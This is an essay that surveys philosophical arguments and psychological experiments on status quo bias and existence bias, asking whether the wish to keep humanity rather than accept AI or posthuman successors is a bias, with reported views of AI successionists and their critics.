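# Status quo bias, existence bias and the reversal test in judgments about preserving humanity

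## The preference for keeping humanity and the charge that it is a bias

Many people would want humanity to go on even if a better population of beings could take its place. Some philosophers and technologists think this preference is a mistake, and one explanation they offer is that people tend to favour whatever already exists. Psychologists have studied that tendency for decades, and philosophers have devised tests meant to distinguish a biased preference for the present state of things from a well-founded one. Others reply that some preference for existing things is rational, or that the wish to keep humanity has a different source.

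In a simple example, the successor case, humanity's future is worth 100, counting everything good and bad in it, and the future of a population of successors is worth 120. Only one of these futures can happen, and choosing the successors kills nobody now alive. For example, the last humans might live out full lives and have no children while the successors establish themselves. Successors are beings that would take humanity's place, and they may be machine minds or posthumans, the radically altered descendants of human beings. A replacement is a change after which successors exist and humans do not, whether or not the change kills anyone.

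The figures have no unit, and their exact size matters less than the fact that the count is impartial and complete. It already includes the loss of human languages, music and family life, and the successors' future still comes out ahead, by 120 to 100. Someone who chooses humanity anyway gives up 20. If we describe that choice as multiplying the value of humanity's future by a weight, the weight must be greater than 1.2, because 1.2 × 100 = 120. Much of the dispute is about whether anything justifies a weight above 1.

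The usual argument for believing in the 120 relies on total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary hostile to that view, explains that if AIs can feel, they might get more pleasure from each watt of power than humans do, and there could be far more of them. It cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that would leave humans 0.01% of resources and give the rest to the AIs. The successor case stipulates that no such compromise is possible. This is artificial, but it forces a choice that people could avoid if the resources were divided.

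Many people still want to keep humanity when offered a better replacement. Some feel that the end of humanity would be a loss that no gain elsewhere makes up for. Others feel they belong to humanity roughly as they belong to a family, and would not trade either for a better one. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel gives a third reason, that value is always value to someone and "we're valuable to us". Samuel also thinks most people are not at all comfortable with replacement, which is a reporter's impression, but a believable one.

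### The dispute over successionism

The hope that machines will inherit the world is older than today's AI. In a 1989 article, which Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he "cheerfully" believed humanity had entered its last century, and he welcomed the machines as "the children of our minds". By 2026 people with such views were called AI successionists. Samuel's article, published in May, reports on a New York symposium about the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and the organiser, Dan Faggella, told them that trying to preserve the human species as it is would be silly. The statistician Olle Häggström has also written an essay on the successionists. It is hard to say how many there are. AI Frontiers cites one person's estimates, those of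 Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley: roughly one AI professional in ten would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally better than we are, and one in twenty because they think it will be fitter to survive. A Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts, calls the outlook a niche position with influential believers.

Critics of successionism disagree about who counts as a successionist. Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objected in October that the word "successionism" hides a second group, people who reject replacement by newly built machines but want posthumans descended from us to supplant the species. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist". The distinction is useful, but the accusation is weaker because it rests largely on Torres's inference that posthumans would see no reason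 to keep ordinary humans around, and Torres grants that some people want the two to coexist. AI Frontiers, writing in September, instead sorts successionists by motive, with utilitarians wanting more wellbeing and accelerationists wanting more intelligence, complexity and energy use. It treats the utilitarians as the greater danger, but allows that perhaps none of the influential figures it names would endorse extinction. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a third attitude, closer to resignation, in an employee of a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently but says he would prefer a different outcome. Humans would lose control in that future but continue to exist, so they would not be replaced.

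### The charge set out as an argument

In these public quarrels the usual accusation against people who side with humanity is speciesism. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, made it against Elon Musk in 2015, when Musk disagreed with him about letting digital minds take over. Speciesism is unfair favour towards a kind of being. The accusation of bias towards what exists is a different one, because it implies that people would side with whatever kind happened to be in place. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the accelerationist movement, comes nearer to it with his complaint about "staying perpetually anchored to the human form". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

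1. People prefer that humanity continue even when they are told to assume that the successor is better.
2. People favour what exists because it exists.
3. This tendency explains the preference in (1).
4. The tendency does not track value: a thing's being already there does not make it better than the alternatives.
5. So the preference for keeping humanity should carry little or no weight in deciding what ought to happen.

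This is a debunking argument, which holds that a judgment deserves less trust because its cause does not track the truth. Suppose a wine taster gives a bottle top marks, and we learn that the price on the label determined the score. We can no longer rely on the score as a reason to believe the wine is good, though it may still be good. Similarly, if the five steps succeed, they remove one consideration against replacing humanity but do not show that replacing it would be right. The case for the successors still has to rest on something else, which in the example is the stipulated 120.

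The five steps need different kinds of support. The first is a claim about what people prefer, so surveys and careful thought experiments are relevant to it, but their results are easy to misread. A respondent who is told that the successors' future is better, privately lowers its value to 80 and then picks humanity has not shown the preference that the argument requires.

Laboratory experiments bear on the second step. A researcher can offer two groups the same options, change only which one is presented as current, and see whether the choices change too. The step covers two tendencies. Status quo bias, which concerns choices, is a tendency to prefer an option because it is the current state of affairs, though whether this is always irrational is disputed. Existence bias, which concerns evaluations, is a tendency to treat the mere fact that something exists as evidence that it is good. A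 person could show either tendency without the other.

Critics of the preference seem most likely to take the third step for granted. People may favour what exists, and also favour humanity, without the first fact explaining the second, just as a vain singer may also have a good voice. To support the causal claim, one has to ask whether people would still prefer humanity if it did not already exist. No experiment can create that situation, so philosophers rely on hypothetical cases. The best known is the reversal test, in which people who reject a change in one direction must say whether they would welcome the opposite change and, if not, why the present level should be best.

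The fourth step is a claim in moral philosophy, and no experiment settles it. It is false if we have some reason to keep an existing valuable thing beyond the value it contributes. A tendency to favour existing things would then be a response, though perhaps a clumsy one, to a real reason.

The fifth step is an inference that depends on how much of the preference the bias explains. Suppose someone values the successors' future at 120 and humanity's at 100, but gives humanity's a weight of 1.5, which raises it to 150. If the bias accounts for 0.2 of that weight, removing it leaves 1.3, and they still value humanity's future more, at 130 to 120. If it accounts for 0.4, removing it leaves 1.1, and they value the successors' future more, at 120 to 110. The critic therefore has to show that the bias is large enough to reverse the preference, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

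Debunking also works in the other direction. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay on how such beliefs spread, notes that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about and argues that ideologies that relieve the discomfort will tend to catch on. On this account, successionism relieves it by presenting replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The essay mostly describes a mechanism and does not measure how many successionists came to their view this way. But if the mechanism is real, some people's confidence in the 120 also has a cause that does not track value. That would not justify the preference for humanity, but it does suggest that neither side can win just by pointing to where the other's beliefs came from.

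### Other explanations of the same preference

At least five explanations other than status quo bias and existence bias could account for why someone chooses humanity. More than one may apply to the same person, and small changes to the successor case help to tell them apart.

The simplest explanation is that people don't believe the successor really is better. They may fail to assume a value of 120 even when told to, and outside the thought experiment they have good grounds for doubt. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a future in which a cloud of tiny machines turns everything into paperclips and has no art or philosophy. Consciousness is the first consideration it raises for those who welcome successors. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that the successors would feel nothing, and that their future would then be worth 0. The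 expected value of choosing them is 0.8 × 120 = 96, which is less than the 100 for keeping humanity. Any doubt greater than one in six has the same effect, and a person who keeps humanity on these grounds has given it no extra weight. People can also reject the 120 without doubting that machines can be conscious. Someone who cares about wellbeing has no reason to accept the figure if an accelerationist reached it by counting intelligence or energy use.

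Caution is easily confused with disbelief, but a cautious person may accept 120 as the best estimate and still point out that replacement is irreversible and the estimate may change. If the choice can wait, keeping humanity for now leaves both futures open. This reason for waiting disappears if someone must choose today and 120 already allows for the risks. The successor case is designed to exclude this reason, so anyone who still prefers to keep humanity in that case must have another reason, unless they are bringing their everyday caution into the example without noticing. They may well be, since hardly any real choice comes with guaranteed figures.

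Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that results from not acting. It would make people reluctant to bring a replacement about. To isolate its effect, suppose that the successors will take over unless somebody intervenes, again without killing anyone. A person moved only by omission bias should let them take over, while a person attached to humanity should want to intervene. Some philosophers think the line between doing and allowing harm matters morally. If they are right, reluctance to bring about a replacement is not always a bias.

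Partiality means giving extra weight to one's own, in this case humans, whether or not they are part of the status quo. Samuel's remark that we are valuable to us is partial in this sense, and so is Nina Panickssery's defence of preferring humans. AI Frontiers recommends a theory called Eigenism, which weights each individual's concern for others by how closely connected they are, as a parent cares more for a child than for a stranger. Verdon, in an interview that Truthdig quotes, traces the preference for "team human" to a genetically based liking for in-groups. Whether or not he is right, that is a different cause from status quo bias. Suppose machine minds had always lived on Earth and someone proposed letting them fade out so that a human population could begin. A partial human would be drawn to the proposal, while someone who merely favours what exists would keep the machines.

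Conservatism about value is the view that there is reason to preserve existing valuable things even when something equal or better could replace them. A contributor to *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates it with an engineered forest. The trees grow handholds and walkways, mushrooms light the paths at night, nothing bites, and the bears never attack. The contributor thinks such a forest would be wonderful but would not want it to replace all existing forests. Conservatism is the hardest of the five to separate from status quo bias, because it recommends nearly the same choices. In the world of ancient machine minds, a conservative would also keep the machines, provided that they were valuable. The two should differ over worthless things, which a conservative has no reason to keep but a person with status quo bias may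 cling to anyway. When the existing thing is good, as humanity is in the successor case, the choice alone does not show whether it comes from conservatism or from bias. The disagreement then depends on the fourth step of the argument, whether the existence of a valuable thing can itself be a reason to keep it.

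## Status quo bias: what the experiments show and what counts as a bias

People often have good reasons to like what they already have. Someone who has bought the same make of car for twenty years may think it is the best. The second step of the debunking argument is that people favour what exists because it exists. Experiments on this step therefore vary only which option is current.

### The inherited portfolio

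Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for this bias with a questionnaire for 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited a large sum of money from a great-uncle and must choose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the other versions, the great-uncle left a portfolio, much of it already in one of those four investments, and the student decides whether to leave it there. The question states that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. Each student saw only one version, and each of the four investments was the existing one in some version. If students cared only about risk and return, the share choosing each investment should have been about the same in every version.

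| Investment | Share choosing it when it was current | Share in the neutral list | Share when another was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |

Each of the four investments was most popular when it was the current one. The groups were small, though, and the 47% represents nine of nineteen students. The evidence is stronger across all six questions, which had four options each. Of those 24 options, 17 were most popular as the current choice, less popular in the neutral list and least popular when another option was current.

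Samuelson and Zeckhauser also pooled the answers to estimate the size of the effect. When an option was current, its share was roughly 0.177 plus 0.83 times its share in the neutral list. If two options split the neutral list evenly, making one of them current would therefore give it 59% of the choices. An option that only 39% of people would otherwise choose could win a bare majority. Popular options would gain much less, since an option with 10% in the neutral list would rise to 26%, while one with 90% would rise only to about 92%.

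Another question came closer to putting a value on the bias. Students played the head of a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Those who started in the old building would give up the equivalent of 10.1% of the rent, on average, to be in the new one. Those who started in the new building wanted a 22.4% rent cut to move to the old one. The difference between the buildings was the same in both versions, so if we take the midpoint, about 16%, as its true value, the starting position shifted the valuation by about 6 percentage points in either direction.

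### Replications and real customers

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it found. They registered their plans in advance and repeated four of its questions online with 311 and then 316 American participants. The bias reappeared in three of the four. It was strongest when participants divided a road-safety budget, where the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was. It also appeared in a choice between college jobs and, more weakly, in the question about the inherited portfolio, where some of the differences could have been due to chance.

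The result for the fourth question, about the colour of a new car, mostly failed to replicate. In 1988, 53% of students chose red when it was the current colour, and 15% did when another colour was. The first replication found no significant effect for any colour, and the second found one for two colours out of four. Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons: most people know which colours they like, changing the order takes only a word to the dealer, and the dealer had imposed the current colour just two days earlier. They could not test these explanations, but the first fits the earlier estimate that the bias has less effect where preferences are firm. They also advise caution about calling the bias pervasive, which seems right.

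The effects look larger outside the laboratory, but they are harder to interpret. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, surveyed electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer ranked six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% ranked their current package first, and 5.7% preferred the other group's package, with more power cuts and 30% lower rates. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% ranked their current package first, and 5.8% would pay 30% more for the reliable one.

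These customers were not assigned to their packages at random. People who live with power cuts may buy candles and learn to cope, and then a better supply really is worth less to them. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, a review of this research, concede that they cannot rule this out. But they point out that habit could not explain the questionnaire results, because participants had no time to get used to the inheritance they were asked to imagine.

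Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in the health plans of Harvard employees. Among those aged 52 to 61, half of the people who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with about a quarter of new enrollees. But when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that still let patients choose their doctor, 466 members moved to it within a year. Some of the apparent inertia may have been a reasonable wish to keep the same doctor.

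### Mugs, chocolate and attachment

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports the best-known experiment in this field, though two critics of status quo bias decline to use it. Students filled in a short questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate. They could then swap one for the other by raising a card. The gifts were assigned at random, so about half the students should have been holding the one they liked less, but around 90% kept what they had.

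Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, think the students' preference for keeping their gifts may not be a bias. The students may have become attached to the gifts within minutes. Such an attachment is neither rational nor irrational, and it is a good reason to keep a mug. Bostrom and Ord find this explanation less likely for the portfolio and electricity choices. They also deny that a person's own attachment justifies favoring the status quo in a moral judgment, which is about which outcome is better rather than which one the person likes. Other people's attachments do count among the consequences.

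Kahneman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which half of a class received pens and everyone later chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56% chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others. The owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the others did, so owning a pen seems to have made them mind giving it up more.

### Why people stay with what they have

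Loss aversion, giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, would produce this reluctance. For small and moderate sums of money, Kahneman and colleagues put the ratio at about two to one. Suppose job B scores 6 points higher than job A for good company and 4 points lower for its commute. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally should take B. Someone who has job A and counts losses double will see a move to B as a gain of 6 and a loss of 8, and will stay. Someone who also counts losses double but has job B will see a move to A as a gain of 4 and a loss of 12, and will stay too. Their preferences are reference-dependent, meaning that they change with what a person currently has.

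Loss aversion also affects choices when the status quo is not an option. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment in which people whose training post was ending chose between a 20-minute commute to a job with little company and a 60-minute commute to a more sociable one. When the old post was isolated but only 10 minutes away, 70% took the nearer job. When the old post was sociable but 80 minutes away, 33% did.

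Psychologists often infer loss aversion from people's reluctance to trade, so using it to explain that reluctance risks circularity. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010), in *Loss aversion and status quo label bias*, reduced this risk by measuring people's aversion to particular losses. They found that labelling a policy the status quo made it more attractive, and that a model based on those potential losses predicted by how much. Their result differs from the pen result in that the label changed how good the policy seemed. Loss aversion is probably not the whole explanation, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias in questions that mentioned no gains or losses, such as the one about car colours, though that is the question that later failed to replicate.

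Switching costs are a more ordinary cause. Changing jobs may mean moving house and losing friends, and a person who stays put to avoid this has made no mistake. The experiments try to exclude switching costs, but participants may imagine them anyway. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this happened with the college jobs. That would help explain why the bias was still found there but not in the choice of a colour, which takes almost no effort to change.

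Regret is a third cause. People tend to feel worse about a bad result when it follows from something new they did than when they did nothing, so they may stay with the status quo to avoid regret. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of parents who would never leave a sleeping baby alone for a 15-minute errand but would readily take the baby along in the car, although the drive is arguably more dangerous. The example also shows that regret is closely tied to social norms and to omission bias. Other experiments separate omission bias from a preference for the current state.

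### Two definitions

These causes do not all involve mistakes, so it matters what "bias" means. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, leaves out irrationality and defines it as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. Here "because" refers to what motivates people, whether or not they are right.

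Nebel offers a counterfactual test for status quo bias. Suppose we learned that the outcome we prefer was not the status quo after all. If we would then stop preferring it, that is good evidence of status quo bias, and if we would still prefer it, that is good evidence against. The test does not detect irrationality, because a preference can depend on the status quo and still be sensible. For example, an American may want to keep miles and pounds only because converting the country to metric would cost so much. Had the country always been metric, the same person would want to keep kilometres.

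Nebel also rejects a narrower definition, on which people show the bias only if they prefer something *merely* because it is the status quo. Almost everyone in the experiments must have had other reasons as well, and the usual explanations, such as loss aversion, already involve other motives. So a person can defend humanity by talking about music and family life and still show status quo bias, if those things would stop moving them once humanity was no longer the status quo.

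The definition of status quo bias determines whether the critic must argue separately for the fourth step of the debunking argument, the claim that the tendency does not track value. On Bostrom and Ord's definition, the fourth step is true automatically, because a preference that tracked value would not be inappropriate and so would not count as status quo bias. But the second step is then harder to establish. The portfolio experiment shows that people's choices change when the current option changes, and the critic must still show that the change is an error. On Nebel's neutral definition, the experiments support the second step directly, but the fourth needs its own argument, which Nebel thinks fails in some cases. A critic who uses Nebel's definition to cite the experiments and then Bostrom and Ord's to dismiss the preference has skipped the argument that the fourth step needs.

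Bostrom and Ord admit that irrationality is hard to prove. They say only that the evidence as a whole suggests a widespread bias, and they propose the reversal test to detect it in particular cases. The neutral definition is still more useful for the successor case, because the dispute there is about whether favouring existing things is a mistake.

### From portfolios to a species

In the portfolio experiment, the people who stuck with the current option plausibly made an error, since the great-uncle's investments were an accident and nobody thinks municipal bonds deserve to continue for their own sake. Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's examples is harder to judge. The West German government had to relocate a small town to mine the lignite beneath it, and its planners suggested scores of layouts for the new site. The townspeople chose one extraordinarily like the winding plan of the old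 town. Samuelson and Zeckhauser regard this as status quo bias, since the old layout was probably inefficient. But a town has purposes besides efficiency, and the residents may have cared about the shape of the place they came from. Wanting to preserve humanity seems more like the residents' choice than like keeping the bonds.

The experiments are also hard to extend to the survival of humanity because the bias is strongest where people have no firm view, and most people presumably feel more strongly about humanity's survival than about treasury bills. On the other hand, Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect more bias in real decisions than in their questionnaire, because people have lived with the real status quo, are invested in it and may not notice that they have a choice. These reasons all apply to humanity. The work on policy labels is some evidence that the bias affects judgments about public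 questions, but choosing between policies is very different from choosing between humans and their successors.

Even if the tendency does carry over, its size depends on how people describe the choice to themselves. Someone who sees replacement as losing humanity's 100 and gaining the successors' 120, and who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, will compare 200 with 120 and refuse. Ordinary loss aversion would then more than explain the preference. Someone who sees only a net gain of 20 has no loss to overweight. The office question suggests a smaller effect. People who could move to the better building acted as though the move was worth about 62% of its estimated true value, and the same discount would shrink the successors' lead from 20 to about 12, which still favours the successors. Both calculations are only illustrative, since the first borrows its ratio from small sums of money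 and the second from office rents.

People may also refuse to weigh the two futures at all. Kahneman and colleagues discuss surveys that asked how much money people would accept to lose things like clean air or well-kept public parks. Often half or more of the respondents protested, for instance by refusing to sell or by demanding an infinite amount. Kahneman and colleagues attribute these answers partly to a moral attitude. Someone who would not exchange humanity for successors worth 120, or even 1,200, is more like these respondents than like an heir who leaves the great-uncle's bonds where they are, and the portfolio experiments do little to explain that refusal.

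## Existence bias: treating what exists as good

Loss aversion and switching costs can explain a preference only when someone has something to give up. A visitor admiring an oak tree in a park has no choice to make and nothing to lose, but may still find the tree more beautiful after hearing that it is very old. Existence bias can affect such judgments.

In the successor case, status quo bias would lead someone to choose humanity's future, valued at 100, over the successors' future, valued at 120. Existence bias would make those values hard to accept, since humanity's future would seem better than the example assumes because humanity exists and the successors do not. Someone who doubts that the successors' future would be better may have good reasons, or may be showing existence bias.

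### The experiments

The social psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall published the main experiments in 2009. The Overcoming Bias post *Status Quo Institution Bias* quotes their summary. In two studies, people rated an existing state of affairs more favourably than an alternative. One scenario concerned a university's degree requirements, and the researchers told students that any change was ten years away and would not affect them. In another study, people who imagined an event thought it more likely to happen, and the more likely they thought it was, the better they rated it. People also found a form more attractive when the researchers described it as more common.

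The effect found for imagined events could lead people to favour the successors. If people think better of whatever they expect to happen, someone convinced that machines will take over will tend to think better of the takeover.

Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, reused the degree scenario with 137 undergraduates and did not find the bias. The students rated how "good" and "right" requirements of 32 and 38 credit hours were, and their ratings barely depended on which one the university supposedly already had.

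The bias did appear in two other studies by the same team. In one, 111 students read about two candidates for a city council, Mike Dever and Matt Petty, and the researchers decided at random which to call the incumbent. On a scale from 1 (for Dever) to 9 (for Petty), the average answer was 4.48 when Dever was the incumbent and 5.23 when Petty was. In the other, 130 students judged a law on billboards on a scale from 1 (the city should prohibit them) to 9 (the city should allow them). The average was 4.73 when the city supposedly prohibited billboards and 5.65 when it supposedly allowed them. These shifts are moderate, at roughly 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

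Half of the students in the election study read that the vote was in their own town in Arkansas, and the other half read that it was in a distant city in Indiana. The incumbent's advantage was about the same in both groups. This suggests that people don't need a personal stake to show the bias, although 111 students are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The billboard study also came closer to the successor case, because the students then saw evidence about which law was better. When four kinds of evidence supported changing the law, two supported keeping it and two were neutral, the existing law lost its advantage in the students' final recommendations. But they still rated evidence of this strength as a better justification for keeping a law (6.23 out of 9) than for changing one (5.28). Telling people that the alternative is better therefore seems to weaken the bias without removing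 it, though the change in the students' recommendations was only borderline statistically significant.

Blanchar and colleagues found a larger effect on how much justification people wanted. The students in the degree study did not rate the existing requirement as better, but they wanted more and stronger reasons for changing it (6.36 out of 9) than for keeping it (5.34). Across seven samples with 535 people, this gap averaged 0.69 standard deviations. Someone may therefore have no inflated opinion of humanity and still demand unusually strong proof that successors would be better. This demand matters a great deal outside the thought experiment, but within it we are supposed to treat the figure of 120 as already proven.

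### Older things seem better

*Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes a second series of studies, in which Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall varied how long something had supposedly existed. In the first, students rated a degree requirement more highly the longer they believed it had been in place. Loss aversion could have explained that result, because the question raised the prospect of a change. The researchers therefore asked people to evaluate acupuncture, with no choice to make, and varied only how long it had supposedly been practised. People rated it more highly when they were given a longer history.

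These participants may have reasoned that a treatment lasts because it works. To exclude this explanation, the researchers tested judgments of beauty and taste. People enjoyed looking at a painting more, and gave a live oak a higher aesthetic value, when they believed it was older. In the final study, everyone tasted the same chocolate, but half heard that the brand had been on the market for 3 years and half heard 73 years. Those who heard 73 gave it higher ratings. When asked for their reasons, they mentioned taste, texture and smell, and nobody mentioned the brand's age.

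The oak is a doubtful example of bias, since great age can be part of what makes a tree impressive. The chocolate is better evidence because no one can taste a brand's age. But the participants may have inferred that a lasting brand must be good, and this expectation may have changed how the chocolate tasted to them. Their failure to mention the brand's age doesn't rule this out, because people often don't know what has influenced them.

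In a related study, Smiley and Fisher reported in 2022 that people think better of a technology if it already existed when they were born, but a recent replication failed. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with 396 Americans, who read about an obscure material called aerogel. Half read that it was invented 15 years before their own birth, and half that it was invented 15 years after. On a scale from −3 to 3, the first group rated aerogel's effect on society at 1.15 and the second at 1.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result also counts slightly against the longevity bias, because among participants of the same age, those in the first group were told aerogel was 30 years older. But the original effect was small, at 0.25 standard deviations, and a study of this size had only about a 70% chance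 of detecting it. The new estimate of 0.10 is imprecise enough to be compatible with the original.

Existence bias is less well established than status quo bias. Much of the evidence for it comes from one group of researchers and their students, and when the group reused the degree scenario, it got a null result.

### People who prefer the new

The averages may also hide opposite tendencies in different people. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change rated common or long-standing things more favourably, while people who accept change rated them less favourably. A reanalysis of earlier data found that the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social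 Inequality*, found that people differ in how far they equate long existence with goodness, and that these differences predict how legitimate they think social inequality is.

If this is right, the second step of the debunking argument, that people favour what exists because it exists, is true of some people, but others do the reverse. Someone who resists change may overrate humanity because it already exists, while an enthusiast for new technology may underrate it for the same reason, and may find 120 easy to believe because the successors would be new. A survey could test whether successionists are more accepting of change than other people. Until one does, a critic can't assume that existence bias distorts only one side's judgment.

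### When existence is evidence

People who infer goodness from existence are not always mistaken. Suppose that half of a city's new restaurants are good and half are bad. Each year, 10% of the good ones close, as do 40% of the bad ones, because customers stop coming. After five years, 59 of every 100 good restaurants will still be open, but only 8 of every 100 bad ones. A visitor who knows only that a restaurant has lasted five years can therefore be 88% confident that it is good, since 59 ÷ (59 + 8) = 0.88. The inference is sound because bad restaurants close at a higher rate than good ones.

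However long something has lasted, its survival is evidence of quality only to the extent that good things survive at a higher rate than bad ones. Doctors drained blood from their patients for about two thousand years, usually doing more harm than good. Many patients recovered anyway, and doctors could blame the disease when others died, so they had no reliable way to discover the harm, and the treatment's long history showed very little about whether it worked. Suppose that in each century doctors abandoned 5% of their useful treatments and 5% of their harmful ones. After twenty centuries, about 36% of each group would remain. If half of the treatments were useful at the start, half of the survivors would be useful too.

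An Overcoming Bias post attacking complacency about social institutions makes a similar concession. The parts already in a car are better than random replacements, and when institutions differ from place to place, the better ones have probably spread further. But the post argues that people greatly overestimate how well their institutions work, partly because they see purposes everywhere. For example, young schoolchildren preferred the explanation that rocks are pointy to stop animals from sitting on them. People who assume that everything is there for a good reason will think that bad things have been weeded out even when nothing has removed them. In *Perceiving the status quo* (Yates, 2016), the psychologist Christina Tworek also says that how we explain the world influences our beliefs about right and wrong.

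It is hard to say how many participants in the experiments made an error. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels carried no information, but the participants did not know that. Such labels are normally some evidence of quality, since an incumbent councillor has already won an election and a brand that lasts 73 years has presumably pleased a lot of customers. In the study of common forms, the participants' judgments look more like a mistake, because how common a form is has no bearing on its beauty unless something removes ugly forms.

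*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), a short essay critical of Bostrom and Ord, defends the tendency as a whole, arguing that such innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. This may be true, since trusting what has lasted would often serve people well in a world where they soon notice bad tools and poisonous foods. But a habit that is useful on average can still mislead people where nothing has weeded out the bad cases, and it can help them survive without helping them judge what is valuable.

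### What humanity's survival shows

Humanity has passed a test of survival and reproduction, because our ancestors lived through ice ages, famines and epidemics for long enough to have children. But some traits that help with survival and reproduction, such as jealousy and a readiness to fight, can make lives worse. Suppose that species with good futures are 1.2 times as likely to have survived this long as species with bad ones, perhaps because cooperation helps a species survive and also improves its future. Someone who began with even odds that humanity's future would be good could then raise that probability to about 55%, a much smaller increase than in the restaurant example, where survival raised the probability from 50% to 88%.

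This also leaves out the successors, which we would need to compare with humanity. They don't exist because nobody has made them yet, which is no evidence that their future would be worse than ours. They are like a restaurant that hasn't opened yet, rather than one that failed and closed. Human institutions such as courts and universities have faced some competition and may be better for it, but they competed only with other human institutions, never with anything that machine minds might build.

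In the successor case, humanity's survival so far can't count as a further reason to preserve it, because the two figures are already complete. Adding a bonus because humanity has lasted counts the same evidence twice. In real decisions, where nobody knows the figures, survival can still count for a little. This argument is separate from, and weaker than, the arguments that evolution has tuned particular human traits and that people often break complex working systems when they try to replace them.

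### Judges who are human

These experiments are harder to apply to judgments about humanity, because the participants judged chocolate, trees and city laws from the outside, while everyone who has so far judged humanity is human.

At least one effect related to existence bias doesn't depend on belonging to the group being judged. In *Towards Understanding Choice Biases*, Pryor found that participants' preferences moved towards the norms of a group they didn't belong to, although the theory being tested predicted that they would avoid conforming to those norms. So humans could favour humanity partly because it exists, as they might favour any established population. But people can also show loyalty to their own group by believing that it is better than others, and a human who favours humanity for this reason is showing partiality rather than existence bias.

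Familiarity is a further complication. In *Familiarity Bias*, Blanchar (2016) reviews evidence that people come to like things simply by encountering them repeatedly. This may be because harmless encounters teach us that a thing is safe, or because familiar things are easier to take in and we mistake that ease for merit. The chocolate study avoided this problem because both groups tasted the same product, but we can't avoid it when comparing humans, whom we meet every day, with successors no one has met.

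An experiment could separate the effect of existence from those of membership and familiarity by describing two alien species on a distant planet and choosing at random which one lives there and which would replace it. Someone who favours humans only out of partiality should have no preference between the aliens, while someone with existence bias should rate the resident species more highly. If people favoured the residents, it would be much more plausible that existence bias also contributes to the preference for humanity. The experiment would not show how much it contributes, because people know far more about human life than about the aliens, so they have less need to rely on the mere fact of existence when judging humanity.

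## What people say about extinction and replacement

Nobody seems to have run the experiment with two alien species. Researchers have instead asked people how bad human extinction would be, and how they feel about enhanced humans, uploaded minds and a world run by AI. The answers are relevant to the first step of the debunking argument, that people prefer humanity even to a successor they assume to be better, and to the third, that a tendency to favour what exists explains this preference.

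Most people think human extinction would be bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that 78% of 183 Americans surveyed said so. Asked how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, participants gave an average answer of 6.0 out of 7. There was a fairly strong correlation (0.51) between expecting a better future and thinking extinction would be worse. We would expect this if people were thinking about what would be lost, although people who are fond of humanity may also be more hopeful about its future.

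### Losing most people and losing everyone

The main experiments in the paper adapt a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people which was worse, the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100%. The first step kills four times as many people, so anyone who thinks the second is worse must care about something besides the number of deaths, such as the loss of all future generations. Schubert and colleagues say that these people find extinction "uniquely bad".

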